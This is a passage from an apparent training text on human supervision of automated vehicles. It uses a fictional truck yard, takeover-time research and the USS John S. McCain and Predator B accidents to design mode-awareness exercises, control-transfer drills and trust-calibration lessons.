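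Suppose a trainee in the yard thinks supervised and independent autonomy are a single mode called "automatic". The mistake is natural because the truck does all the driving in both. In supervised autonomy, the truck displays each planned manoeuvre for five seconds and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it. In independent autonomy, it carries out each manoeuvre without displaying it first.

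| What the operator needs to know | Supervised autonomy | Independent autonomy | Safe to merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers and brakes? | The truck | The truck | Yes |
| Will a veto prompt appear before a manoeuvre? | Yes | No | No |
| What does a quiet screen mean? | No manoeuvre will start in the next five seconds | Nothing, as a manoeuvre may start at any time | No |

Stepping through the two diagrams together shows when merging the two modes does harm. Truck 2 starts in supervised autonomy and the trainee thinks "automatic", which is close enough because prompts appear as expected. The trainee then selects independent autonomy to attend to another truck. Truck 2 changes state, but the trainee's model stays in "automatic" because it has no separate state for independent autonomy. A few minutes later, a gate worker radios that a trailer near dock 4 has its doors open. The trainee knows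 that truck 2 is heading for dock 4 but sees no prompt and decides there is time to finish with the other truck first, but truck 2 starts to reverse without prompting.

The trainee used the controls correctly and could have passed a test on what every button does. To correct their mental model, the trainee only needs to split "automatic" into "automatic with prompts" and "automatic without prompts".

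Other simplifications do no harm. In independent autonomy, a truck may stand still because another truck is passing or because a dock door is closed. In both cases it will move off by itself, so an operator can safely think of both as "waiting". A safe stop doesn't count as waiting, because the truck won't move until somebody selects a driving mode.

Software can search for such mismatches when there are too many states to check by hand. In *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, Rushby proposes writing down a plausible mental model and using formal methods to calculate where the machine's behaviour departs from it. He aims to find where the design needs improvement, but a trainer could also build exercises from the mismatches that the designer leaves unchanged.

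The comparison depends on what the analyst includes, so the merged model passes if the analyst forgets that prompts matter to the task. The method also assumes that the operator notices every event on the display, which the Asiana crew did not. And the analyst has to find out what trainees believe, most easily by asking several of them to draw the modes from memory before anyone has corrected them.

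### Exercises that bring out a wrong model

Those drawings also make a good first lesson. Trainees draw each mode as a box and each transition as an arrow, using one colour for changes the operator starts and another for changes the truck starts. Missing arrows for changes the truck starts deserve the most attention, because trainees won't expect those changes. On each arrow, trainees write what the screen will show when the change happens. If none of them know, the design may be at fault.

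But someone who can draw a correct diagram on paper may still be unable to use that knowledge when operating the system. Sarter and Woods concluded that training had to go beyond facts about the automation and connect knowledge to the situations in which people use it. They wanted pilots to practice scenarios built around mode changes, so that they would learn "how to work the system" as well as how it works. They based these recommendations on the mistakes they had seen and did not test a course that followed them.

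Trainees can learn to connect a mode with what the system does next by predicting before they observe. The instructor freezes the simulator and asks which mode truck 2 is in, what it will do in the next ten seconds, and what could make it change mode. The trainee writes down the answers, and the instructor resumes the run. Someone who treats the two autonomous modes as one will write that a prompt is about to appear, then watch the truck reverse without one. Trainees write their answers down because people easily persuade themselves afterwards that they knew. In some runs nothing should happen after the freeze, or trainees will learn that a freeze means trouble.

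Contrasting cases are better suited to exceptions. The instructor runs the same event twice and changes only the mode. For example, the trainee drives slowly at a dummy in the road, with the same speed and camera view each time, and the truck brakes in assisted driving but not in remote manual driving. A contrasting pair for the 777 would have shown the pilot that wake-up could restore speed on a slow approach, but not on the same approach with the autothrottle in HOLD. He was shown only the success, which was accurate but misleading. The two cases have to match closely, because if the light or speed also differs, a trainee may attribute the result to that difference.

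In guided exploration, the instructor gives the trainee a task and the freedom to try things in the simulator. "Find every way to make truck 2 stop showing you prompts" is a good task because it leads trainees to indirect routes like the one at Bangalore. They also learn which methods don't work. When Sarter and Woods asked their pilots to disengage an automatic approach mode, 14 of the 20 suggested at least one method that would have had no effect, and in a real conflict with another aircraft they would have lost time trying it. Without guidance, trainees may settle on the few functions they already like, as many experienced pilots did, so the instructor needs a checklist of transitions and should send the trainee back for any still missing.

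Operators also have to practise with a display that leaves the system's mode or next action unclear. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner on which pilots entered either a vertical speed or a flight path angle in the same window. A descent of 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees, so pilots had to check a separate mode indication to tell them apart. In the yard, the instructor could shrink the tiles until supervised and independent autonomy both read "AUTO", or freeze one camera picture. The trainee should look for a second source, such as the truck's mode log, and if there isn't one, say "I don't know" and order a safe stop. Instructors have to reward that answer, because trainees usually believe guessing looks more competent.

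Some of these exercises should train operators to notice an indication that disappears rather than one that appears. In the pilots' simulator, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed, and its indication vanished from the display directly in front of them. Some pilots took several minutes to notice. Designers ought to replace a vanishing symbol with a warning that appears, and practice is only a stopgap until they do.

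Even a yard operator who works alone can make a habit of reading the new mode aloud from the screen after every change. The operator must say the mode shown on the screen rather than the one they just selected, because the two differ whenever a truck does not carry out a command.

### What people know and what they do

Drivers rarely get exercises like these. Most learn about a car's automation from a salesperson, a manual or the car itself. To test how such information affects drivers, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 people one of three descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead. One description was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one included problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times over six weeks and filled in questionnaires.

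As drivers used the system, the beliefs of all three groups moved towards the correct description. Trust and acceptance rose steadily in the group with correct information and fell in the group that had not heard about the problems. But drivers tended to forget problems they had read about and never met. This is the most worrying result for training, because the limits that operators most need to remember are often the rare ones, and operators may forget a limit mentioned only once, at the start, before it matters. The experiment measured beliefs and attitudes, though, and more accurate beliefs don't always lead to better driving.

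Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, measured how well drivers understood which mode a car was in and what it would do next. Forty drivers aged 39 to 65 used a simulated car that could steer and control its speed but sometimes suspended its automation, for example in sharp bends, in fog or where the road markings had worn away. In a bend, the car could hand back the steering but keep controlling the speed, so drivers had to know which of the two they were responsible for. Everyone received an explanation beforehand. One group then drove with an ordinary visual display, and the other with a display that added sounds, vibration and stiffness in the steering wheel, and an indicator of how close the automation was to its limits. They drove repeatedly over three weeks while the researchers recorded their driving, their gaze and their answers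 to questions about the system.

The richer display increased mode awareness and trust and directed attention better, although the effects depended on the situation. It also improved drivers' knowledge of the automation, but that knowledge did not necessarily lead to better driving when the automation stopped. The experiment varied what drivers saw and felt, not what an instructor taught them, so it doesn't show how well a course would work. Volunteers also had to have a positive attitude to automation to take part. Even so, the result resembles the case of the three pilots who could explain the autothrottle only after the aborted takeoff.

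Operators may know how a system behaves and still perform badly when using it. A driver may know that the automated steering can cut out in a sharp bend but not realize that the bend ahead is sharp enough for this to happen. Another may realize it but steer badly, because steering is a separate skill (the next section covers practice in taking over). A third may remember the rule a second too late. A questionnaire detects none of these problems, so an employer who tests operators only on paper will probably overestimate how well they will perform.

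A person can also act correctly without understanding why. The pilot who handled the aborted takeoff by following procedure would have passed a performance test, but he might have been lost in a variation that the procedure didn't cover. Assessors should score the trainee's prediction and action separately in each run. A trainee who predicts well but acts badly needs more practice in the situation. If the actions are good but the predictions are poor, the trainee needs contrasting cases, including some in which the usual action is wrong.

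Operators fill some of the gaps in their understanding on the job. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots did not feel comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown in service for about three months. They estimated that they had learned about 42% of what they knew while flying in service. These figures are the pilots' own judgements, and people can't account for exceptions they don't know exist. After Sarter and Woods's experiment, some of the pilots were surprised to learn of gaps in their knowledge.

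### When a software update changes the machine

An update can make an operator's previously correct mental model of the system wrong, even if the screen looks the same. What operators learned about the old version then leads them to expect the wrong behaviour, and the most practised are likely to have the firmest expectations.

Pilots who change aircraft types face a similar problem. The Asiana pilot had come to the 777 from the Airbus A320, on which he did not adjust the trim by hand. Trim takes the load off the control column so that the pilot doesn't have to hold it. On the 777, he left the trim alone after disconnecting the autopilot, so he was already pulling on the column at the correct speed. This made the extra pull as the aircraft slowed harder to feel. Bramble thought the habit might have come from the Airbus. Pilots who change types get a course and know that they are in a different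 aircraft, but an operator whose system has been updated may have neither training nor a visible sign that it has changed.

Suppose the manufacturer of the yard trucks removes the veto prompt for reversing into an empty dock in supervised autonomy, because operators have almost never vetoed it. The mode keeps its name, colour and button. When the screen shows no prompt, an experienced operator will still assume that no manoeuvre is about to start, but the truck may now be about to reverse into an empty dock. After the update, every operator is in the same position as the trainee who treated the two autonomous modes as one.

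The same comparison of diagrams works for software updates. The analyst treats the old version's diagram as the operator's model, since that is what a well-trained operator believes, and compares it with the new version's diagram. Operators have to be trained on any mismatch that matters to the task before the update goes live. Changes that produce no such mismatch, such as a smoother route planner, need at most a line in a bulletin. This keeps the lesson short, and operators are more likely to remember one changed rule than to find it among 40 release notes. The analyst needs to know what changed, so the yard's contract should require the manufacturer to report changes in behaviour as well as new features.

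A written notice is probably not enough for a mismatch that matters. Drivers in the experiment by Beggiato and Krems forgot problems they had only read about, and an operator may not meet the new behaviour for weeks. It would be better to run the old and new versions one after the other in the simulator, with the same truck and the same empty dock, and have the operator predict each time whether a prompt will appear. This takes a few minutes, but the trainer has to update the simulator first, or operators will keep learning the old behaviour.

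Removing a protection is more dangerous than adding one, but adding one can also cause problems. If an update made trucks return from remote manual to assisted driving after ten metres, an operator edging past a second piece of plastic sheeting would find the truck braking for no apparent reason, and might report a fault or try to work around the braking.

The yard may also run both versions for a while. If truck 3 updates on Monday and truck 5 on Thursday, "supervised autonomy" means two different things on neighbouring tiles, and the operator must in effect track the software version as another mode. The yard can avoid this by updating all six trucks between shifts. If it can't, each tile should show which behaviour applies, in words such as "no prompt for docking", because an operator watching six trucks won't remember what version 4.2 does.

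## Practising the transfer of control

Operators who know every mode still have to practise moving between them. In a *control transfer*, a task passes from one party to another because the machine changes mode or control moves between people or desks. The receiver may have only seconds to find out what is happening and start dealing with it. Practice should run from the first call until the truck is moving steadily again, because operators can fail at any point in between.

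### The steps of a transfer

*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides a driver's takeover into perception, cognition, decision-making and response. Trainers need two more steps at the end, because a transfer can still go wrong after the operator has acted. The table applies all six steps to the call from truck 3 in the yard.

| Step | What the operator does | How the step can fail |
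|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the tone and finds the flashing tile | Attention stays on truck 5 |
| Orient | Waits for the live picture, finds the pallet and any people, and reads the mode | The operator judges the scene from a frozen picture |
| Decide | Chooses to take over, to advise the truck or to let it stop | The operator takes over out of habit when a stop would be safer |
| Act | Selects assisted driving and steers | The operator selects the wrong truck |
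| Confirm | Reads on the screen who now holds the steering, the speed and the obstacle braking | The command had no effect and nobody noticed |
| Stabilise | Steers until the truck is moving smoothly on its new path | The operator overcorrects, or looks away too soon |

An instructor should time each step of a takeover separately, because two equally late takeovers may need different remedies. An operator who spends eight seconds finding the right tile probably needs a better alarm. One who finds it at once but then spends eight seconds looking for the pallet needs practice with the cameras. Research hasn't settled which alarm is best. Some of the studies that Wu and colleagues review favour sound, light and vibration together, while another favours sound and light alone. One comparison ranks a purely visual signal last.

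### Planned, urgent, unanswered and two-person transfers

In a planned transfer, the operator and the system both have plenty of notice that control will change hands. For example, Truck 2 might be a minute from the end of its mapped lanes. The operator has time to finish orienting before accepting, so the drill should reward doing the steps in order and give no credit for speed.

An urgent transfer usually starts with a *takeover request*, a signal for the operator to take back a task within a stated or implied time. Sometimes the automation fails without issuing a request, and the operator has to detect the failure from the vehicle's movement. Trainees should practise both cases, because people who have only responded to requests may learn to wait for one.

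The operator or the truck may also refuse a transfer or fail to respond. A truck can reject a switch to independent autonomy, and an operator who is busy driving can miss a call. Whichever of them already had the task keeps it, and must either continue or stop the truck safely. Stopping can also cause problems. Wu and colleagues note that one automated car making an emergency manoeuvre barely affects traffic, but many doing so at once can cause jams or collisions. If the yard's network failed, six trucks might stop in each other's way, and the operator would have to decide which to move first.

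Operators hand control of a truck to each other at a shift change, or when one has too much to do. Unless the software ensures that one of them always has control, each can believe the other is controlling it.

### Calculating the time available

A trainer can work out how long an urgent transfer may take before running the first drill. Suppose a truck travels at *v* = 5 m/s along a straight lane, detects an obstacle 60 m ahead and can brake at *a* = 2 m/s². (All the figures in this calculation are invented.) Its braking distance is

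*v*² / 2*a* = 25 / 4 = 6.25 m

Braking therefore has to begin within the first 60 − 6.25 = 53.75 m, which the truck covers in 10.75 s.

Suppose also that trained operators take 6 s at the median and 12 s at the 95th percentile. The typical operator meets the 10.75 s deadline with 4.75 s to spare. An operator who takes 12 s reaches the brake just as the truck reaches the obstacle, still at full speed. More than one takeover in 20 will miss the deadline, and about 8% will miss it if the times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. With a second of network delay in each direction, the operator has only 8.75 s, and nearly one takeover in five comes too late.

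Practice might shorten the tail, but designers cannot count on it to remove the tail. The truck must therefore begin stopping by itself within 10.75 s, whether or not anyone has answered. A real design would start earlier to leave a margin.

Having the truck slow down when it requests a takeover would be better still. Dropping from 5 m/s to 2 m/s takes 1.5 s and 5.25 m, and from 2 m/s the truck needs only 1 m to stop. It takes about 27 s to cover the remaining 53.75 m at that speed, so the operator has roughly 28 s in all. Training is unlikely to gain that much time. Trainees still need to know that the truck will stop without them, or they may rush the takeover unnecessarily.

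### How long takeovers take, and how much they vary

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first action on the controls. That action shows that the driver has responded, but not whether they understand the traffic.

Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, tested the transfer of control in a deliberately hard case. Drivers in a simulator read a text while the car drove itself at 110 km/h behind another vehicle, which then changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. The car prompted the driver to take over by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button. Two faster cars were approaching in the next lane, and the first entered the blind spot within three seconds, so a driver could take over well within the eight seconds and still have missed the chance to see it.

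Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 hit another vehicle, most often that first fast car. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and let both cars pass. After the run, drivers marked on a plan which vehicles they had seen and each one's speed. Those who had avoided a collision scored somewhat higher, although crashing may have affected what the others remembered. The researchers chose a scenario that had split an earlier group roughly in half, so the 44% collision rate is not an estimate for ordinary roads. They also left out five people, some for technical reasons and others because they lost control, swerved onto the emergency lane or never responded, so the true failure rate in this scenario was probably a little higher.

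Drivers also respond more slowly when they have more time to respond. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had a simulated car drift towards the edge of a bend without any alarm, sometimes gently and sometimes sharply. For each extra second before the car would leave the road, drivers took on average about 0.64 s longer to respond, so their safety margin grew by only 0.36 s. The fitted line gives an average response time of about 2.7 s when the car would have left the road in 4.7 s. A listening task that loaded the drivers' memory reduced the margin by roughly 0.1 s and made it about 10% more variable.

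Drivers left the road in only nine trials (0.25%), but they knew their job was to watch for drift, and each trial lasted 15 seconds. An operator who has monitored a system for an hour without incident would probably do worse.

About 61% of the predicted spread in safety margin came from the same driver responding differently from one trial to the next, and about 35% came from differences between drivers. The sample was small, so these shares are approximate. Even so, one quick takeover is a poor guide to how the same person will respond next time, so an instructor needs to see many runs from each trainee.

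After taking over, drivers need time to steer properly again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, recorded steering, muscle activity and eye movements as 15 drivers took over to avoid an obstacle. The drivers barely steered during the first second, overshot between about two and six seconds, and then became stable. Skilled drivers finished looking around sooner than novices. With less warning, drivers spent less time looking, and some chose a lane before they had taken in the whole scene. The researchers illustrate the stages with only one novice, one average and one skilled driver, so the boundaries are rough, and they would differ for a slow truck on a remote link. Even so, a yard operator who turns back to truck 5 four seconds after taking the wheel of truck 3 may be leaving truck 3 when its steering is least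 stable.

### What takeover practice improves

Practice appears to help people take back control faster. Schnebelen and colleagues describe an earlier trial that compared written material, a tutorial and practical driving. Drivers who had practised regained control soonest, but they did not look around in ways likely to make the takeover safer. The trial did not measure how well they drove afterwards. The trial's researchers concluded that training mainly speeds up the last, physical part of the response. If so, a course that scores trainees on reaction time could produce operators who take the wheel sooner without understanding the situation any better.

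Other results are more encouraging but leave out much that a trainer would want to know. Schnebelen and colleagues cite two meta-analyses. One found that drivers with earlier takeover experience took over faster, and the other found that training improved both the timing of takeovers and some measures of their quality. Wu and colleagues cite work by Rydström and colleagues in which short training kept even novices' takeover times within safe limits. They also cite a programme by Roberts and colleagues, built around mistakes, mentoring and mastery, that improved takeover performance.

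Reading seems to do little to prepare drivers to take over. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Boelhouwer in which an information manual did not help drivers decide when to take over. It also cites a study by Blommer in which drivers who repeatedly had to drive by hand for a while responded faster.

Brief practice in easy conditions does not guarantee success in hard ones. In the experiment by Schnebelen and colleagues, all 113 drivers first drove by hand for eight minutes and switched the automation on and off twice in calm traffic, yet 50 of them later crashed. The experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so the practice may have helped without being enough.

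None of these results shows how many practice runs an operator needs or which equipment is best. Virtual reality makes sense for car drivers, who have to turn their heads to see a mirror. A yard operator already works from screens, so they can practise with simulated trucks at their real desk, which is closer to the job than using a headset.

### The Army study of voluntary and forced handoffs

Operators may also understand a transfer better when they start it themselves. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested this in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, the simulator study with software that estimates workload from the mix of tasks on the screen. Vogl and colleagues had 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours, do four tasks at once: turn off warning lights, tune radios, keep a moving circle on a target and balance fuel tanks. The software could take over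 any of the four and did each about as well as a novice or slightly better.

Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of four conditions. In the voluntary conditions, a switch changed colour to suggest handing a task over or taking it back, and the aviator decided. In the forced conditions, the software moved tasks by itself and the aviator could not overrule it. Two of the four conditions used what the researchers call a transparent display, with an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered a change, and let the aviator adjust some of the software's decisions. The other two used what they call an opaque display, which showed only the switches.

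The researchers measured workload with ratings, task scores, heart activity and pupil size. To measure situation awareness, they froze the simulation and asked aviators what they perceived, understood and expected to happen next. They inferred trust partly from a questionnaire and partly from how long aviators kept watching a task that the software was doing.

The table gives some of the averages, with the reversed scores turned back so that a higher efficiency or task score is better.

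| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Perception (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection, or foreseeing what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
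| Viewing time spent on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Comprehension was clearly better with voluntary handoffs, though perception was slightly worse. Handoff method had a large effect on the combined awareness measures (*p* < 0.001), with the strongest difference in comprehension. It also had a significant effect on the combined trust measures (*p* = 0.002), but this came mainly from where the aviators looked, as their questionnaire ratings of trust hardly changed.

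The results for the display are harder to interpret. Transparency had a significant effect on the combined measures of workload (*p* = 0.002) and awareness (*p* = 0.005), but not on trust (*p* = 0.098). Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload, reduced multitasking efficiency and made it harder to foresee what came next (projection). In their table of averages, however, efficiency and projection are both higher with the transparent display. Either the scores or the written interpretation must have the direction wrong, and until someone resolves this, their advice to use opaque displays by default has weak support. The finding on comprehension is unaffected, because the averages there match the text.

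The size of the handoff method's effect on the aviators' workload and awareness depended on the display they used. The researchers rank opaque displays with voluntary handoffs best overall and transparent displays with forced handoffs worst, but the ranking relies on the same disputed directions.

The study has other limits. It had few participants, used a simple desktop simulator and compared only two extremes of each feature. The forced conditions also combined two disadvantages, since the software acted without asking and the aviators could not undo what it did. A yard operator who can always take back control of a truck might be less affected. One of the sample comprehension questions was about which tasks the software had recently automated, which is easier to answer for people who have just pressed the switch themselves.

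Everyone in the experiment received the same training. They had to score at least 60% on every task, then learned how the transfers worked and did one short practice run in each condition. Because the study tested designs rather than training methods, any lesson for training is an inference. One can reasonably infer that operators need more practice with transfers the machine forces on them than with those they choose. Operators could also make up for some of the lost involvement by saying aloud, after a forced transfer, which tasks were transferred.

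### USS John S. McCain, 2017

On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC while overtaking it in the Singapore Strait. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* reports that 10 people were killed and 48 injured. The main official account is the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

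As the ship entered the strait, one helmsman controlled both steering and thrust. Professional Mariner reports that the commanding officer wanted to split the work so that one person would not be overwhelmed in the busy waterway. The helmsman was to keep the steering, and a sailor at the next console, the lee helm, was to take over the thrust.

While transferring control of the thrust to the lee helm, a crew member unintentionally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman found that the wheel no longer worked and reported a loss of steering. The crew also unlinked the two throttles, which had been moving together, and the propellers then pushed unequally. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the unequal thrust, the apparent loss of steering and a brief turn to port made from a third station, called after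 steering, combined to bring the ship into the tanker's path.

The steering worked throughout, but from a different console. By GlobalSpec's account, the crew had about three minutes between the report and the collision, far longer than the drivers had in any of the experiments above. They spent that time dealing with a failure that had not happened. When a control stops responding, operators need to check who has control before they look for a fault, and this takes practice because an unresponsive wheel seems broken.

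The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain* (2017) describes confusion over who had control of the helm, even though the bridge team numbered ten, including the commanding officer. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds': Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided* reports that some of the watchkeepers did not know a collision was imminent until it happened.

The NTSB blamed insufficient training, inadequate bridge procedures and a lack of oversight by the Navy. The Washington Examiner adds that the crew was unfamiliar with the steering system and that several watchkeepers were severely fatigued. The design also made the mistake easier, because the crew was running the system in a backup manual mode that removed a safeguard against transferring the steering by accident. Better training might have helped the crew regain the steering, but the missing safeguard allowed the accidental transfer.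 The NTSB also criticised the touch-screen controls, and Professional Mariner reports that the Navy decided to replace them with mechanical ones.

### Predator B near Nogales, 2006

A transfer can also fail when only one person is involved. AeroSafety World (2007) reports that a Predator B drone on a US border patrol crashed about ten nautical miles from Nogales International Airport in Arizona at about 3.50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, eight hours after takeoff. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

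The ground station had two almost identical consoles. Normally the pilot flew from the first and a payload operator ran the camera from the second, but either console could fly the aircraft. Each had a *condition lever* whose function depended on whether the console was flying the aircraft or running the camera.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
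|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the engine's fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow | Narrows the iris |

The checklist required the pilot to match the second console's lever to the first before switching control. During the flight the first console locked up, and the pilot switched to the second without following the checklist. The second lever's position had been harmless while that console operated the camera, but it closed the fuel valve when the console took over flying the aircraft, and the engine lost all power.

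The NTSB's statement of probable cause cited both the neglected checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the ground station. The pilot had approval to fly the Predator B only with an instructor present. An instructor might have insisted on the checklist, and in the instructor's absence nobody there was responsible for supervising the pilot.

Console failures were foreseeable. The NTSB listed repeated, unresolved lockups among the contributing factors. According to the Aviation Safety Network, trouble connecting the aircraft to the first console delayed takeoff the evening before the crash, and a technician swapped the main processor cards. Operators who might have to change consoles in flight should first practise doing so under pressure, with the levers set wrongly. The manufacturer could do more by blocking the transfer of control until the second console's levers match the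 first's.

### An exchange that leaves one party in charge

The yard can guard against both kinds of failure with a fixed exchange in which each task is named separately, the receiver checks their controls, and ownership passes at a single moment. The same steps work between two operators or between an operator and a truck.

| Step | Between two operators | From truck to operator | Who holds steering and speed |
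|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | The giver says "Truck 3, steering and speed, ready to hand over" | The screen shows "Truck 3: take steering and speed" | The giver |
| Check | The receiver looks at the live picture and matches their wheel, pedals and gear selector to the truck's | The operator does the same | The giver |
| Accept | The receiver says "I have steering and speed on truck 3" and presses a button | The operator presses the button | The receiver, once the software registers the button |
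| Confirm | The giver reads the receiver's name on the screen, says "You have steering and speed", and lets go | The operator reads aloud "Steering and speed: operator. Obstacle braking: truck" | The receiver |

The giver keeps driving, and the receiver's wheel has no effect, until the software registers the acceptance. After that, only the receiver's wheel works. This prevents a problem Feng and colleagues warn about, in which a driver and a badly designed system both try to take control, or both give it up, at the same time. If the receiver doesn't accept, the giver must keep driving or stop the truck. Operators should avoid "okay" and "got it", which could mean either that they have heard the offer or that they have taken control of the truck.

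If the McCain's crew had used such an exchange, they would have read out that the lee helm controlled both thrust and steering, when the order covered only thrust. That might have exposed the mistake within seconds. But a tired crew can recite the words without reading the screen, so instructors should sometimes set the screen to show something the trainee doesn't expect.

When there's no time for the full exchange, the operator presses the stop button, which needs no acceptance. (A later section covers what the system should log at each step.)

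### A graded series of drills

The drills below begin with the exchange and add time pressure, competing work and faults one at a time. No one has tested this series. Its content comes from the experiments and accidents above, but its order is a matter of judgement.

| Stage | Drill | What the instructor adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchange control of a stationary truck with a colleague and with the truck, in both directions | Nothing, and no time limit |
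| 2 | Take over a truck at walking pace, steer round an obstacle and hand it back | A different place and obstacle each time |
| 3 | Before accepting, state where the truck is, where the nearest person is and whether obstacle braking is on | A camera picture that loads late or freezes |
| 4 | Answer urgent calls with varied deadlines | Some deadlines that nobody could meet safely, so that the right response is to let the truck stop |
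| 5 | Answer a call while driving another truck | A second call before the first transfer is complete |
| 6 | Find out why a transfer went wrong | A refused command, a wheel that does nothing because another desk has the truck, or steering that arrives without control of speed |
| 7 | Deal with silence | A colleague who doesn't answer an offer, a truck that drifts without calling, or a truck that keeps going after nobody answers its call |
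| 8 | Move to another desk while a truck is running | A locked screen, and a gear selector left in reverse at the new desk |
| 9 | Work a full simulated shift | Any of the above, after long quiet periods |

At stage 3, the instructor should time how long trainees take to describe the scene correctly and ignore how fast they touch the wheel. Understanding the scene seems to be the part of a takeover that practice improves least. From stage 4 onwards, trainees must also act in time, and the instructor records both scores. A trainee who acts quickly but then describes the scene wrongly should go back a stage.

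Every fault at stage 6 looks similar at first, because the truck doesn't do what the operator wants. Trainees should learn one routine for all of them: stop the truck, check who holds each task, and only then look for a technical fault. The instructor can recreate the McCain's error by having a colleague take over speed on truck 4 and unexpectedly receive the steering as well. Trainees should play both parts, since the colleague also has to notice the extra task and say so.

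The right response to an unanswered request at stage 7 depends on who is controlling the truck. A trainee who offers truck 4 to a colleague and hears nothing must keep driving or stop it, and must never give up control in the hope that the colleague is listening. When a truck's own request goes unanswered, the trainee should see it stop by itself in most runs. In a few, the automatic stop fails and the trainee has to press the stop button. The instructor should run these failures only on simulated trucks, so that the yard never depends on a trainee to prevent a collision.

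Faults should be less common than normal transfers. If every run contains one, trainees will expect it and watch more closely than they would at work, and they may learn to distrust a truck that usually works (the next section covers how much to rely on it). At stage 9, some hours should pass without a call.

Operators vary so much from run to run that the instructor should repeat each stage on several days and look at the slowest results as well as the typical ones. If a single step causes the slow runs, the trainee can practise only that step. For example, an operator who notices calls promptly but is slow to find the pallet can work through 20 camera pictures in a few minutes without driving.

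## Teaching operators when to rely on the system

An operator who can take over a truck smoothly still has to decide when to leave it alone. In supervised autonomy, the operator has five seconds to veto each manoeuvre. Letting a wrong manoeuvre go ahead is *over-reliance*, and vetoing a right one is *under-reliance*. A course can easily reduce one error while increasing the other. After a day of simulated collisions, trainees will probably veto more of the wrong manoeuvres, but also more of the right ones.

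### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behavior that follows. The review gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty left a faulty navigation system in control for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

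Trust influences whether operators rely on automation, but it isn't the only factor. An operator may trust a truck's automation and still drive by hand because there is no time to select another mode. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens that the review describes, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

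For a trainer, *trust calibration* means matching reliance to how well the system performs in a given mode and situation. Lee and See use "calibration" more narrowly, for the match between trust and the system's capability, and add two properties. *Resolution* is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes. *Specificity* is whether a person trusts a particular function or mode at the present moment, or only the system as a whole.

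An operator's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be wrong in each situation. Suppose a truck makes 900 manoeuvres along marked lanes and gets 99.9% right, then makes 100 into wet docks at night and gets 95% right (the yard figures in this section are invented). Overall, it gets about 99.4% right. An operator who trusts it at that level everywhere trusts it too little in the lanes and too much at the docks, where about five of the six errors occur.

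People can distrust one automated function and still trust others. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. The yard is more complicated because all six trucks run the same software. If truck 3 misjudges wet docks because of a software fault, the operator should expect truck 5 to do the same, but can still trust both in the lanes. If the cause is a dirty sensor, only truck 3 is affected. Operators therefore need to learn why a failure happened so they can judge whether other trucks are likely to fail in the same way.

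### When a check is worth its cost

An operator who checked everything would have no time for the other trucks. Whether a check is worth making depends on the chance *p* that the system is right, the chance *d* that a check catches an error, the loss *L* if a wrong action goes ahead, and the loss *c* from making the check.

Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. With one, the operator pays *c*, and a share 1 − *d* of the errors still gets through, so the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is cheaper when

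(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a check costs £1 and catches 80% of an automated truck's errors, each of which costs £500 if missed. If the truck is right 99% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.8 × £500 = £4, so the operator should check. At 99.9%, it prevents an average loss of £0.40, so the operator should not. The break-even point is 99.75%, or one error in 400.

| Situation | Chance the truck is right | Expected saving from a check | Check at a cost of £1? |
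|---|---|---|---|
| Marked lanes | 99.9% | £0.40 | No |
| Wet docks at night | 95% | £20 | Yes |
| Both together, as one average | 99.41% | £2.36 | Yes |

An operator who uses the average will check every lane manoeuvre for nothing. If other trucks need attention and a check now costs £3, the same operator will stop checking altogether, including at the docks, where a check still saves £20. (The next section deals with the load that checking adds.)

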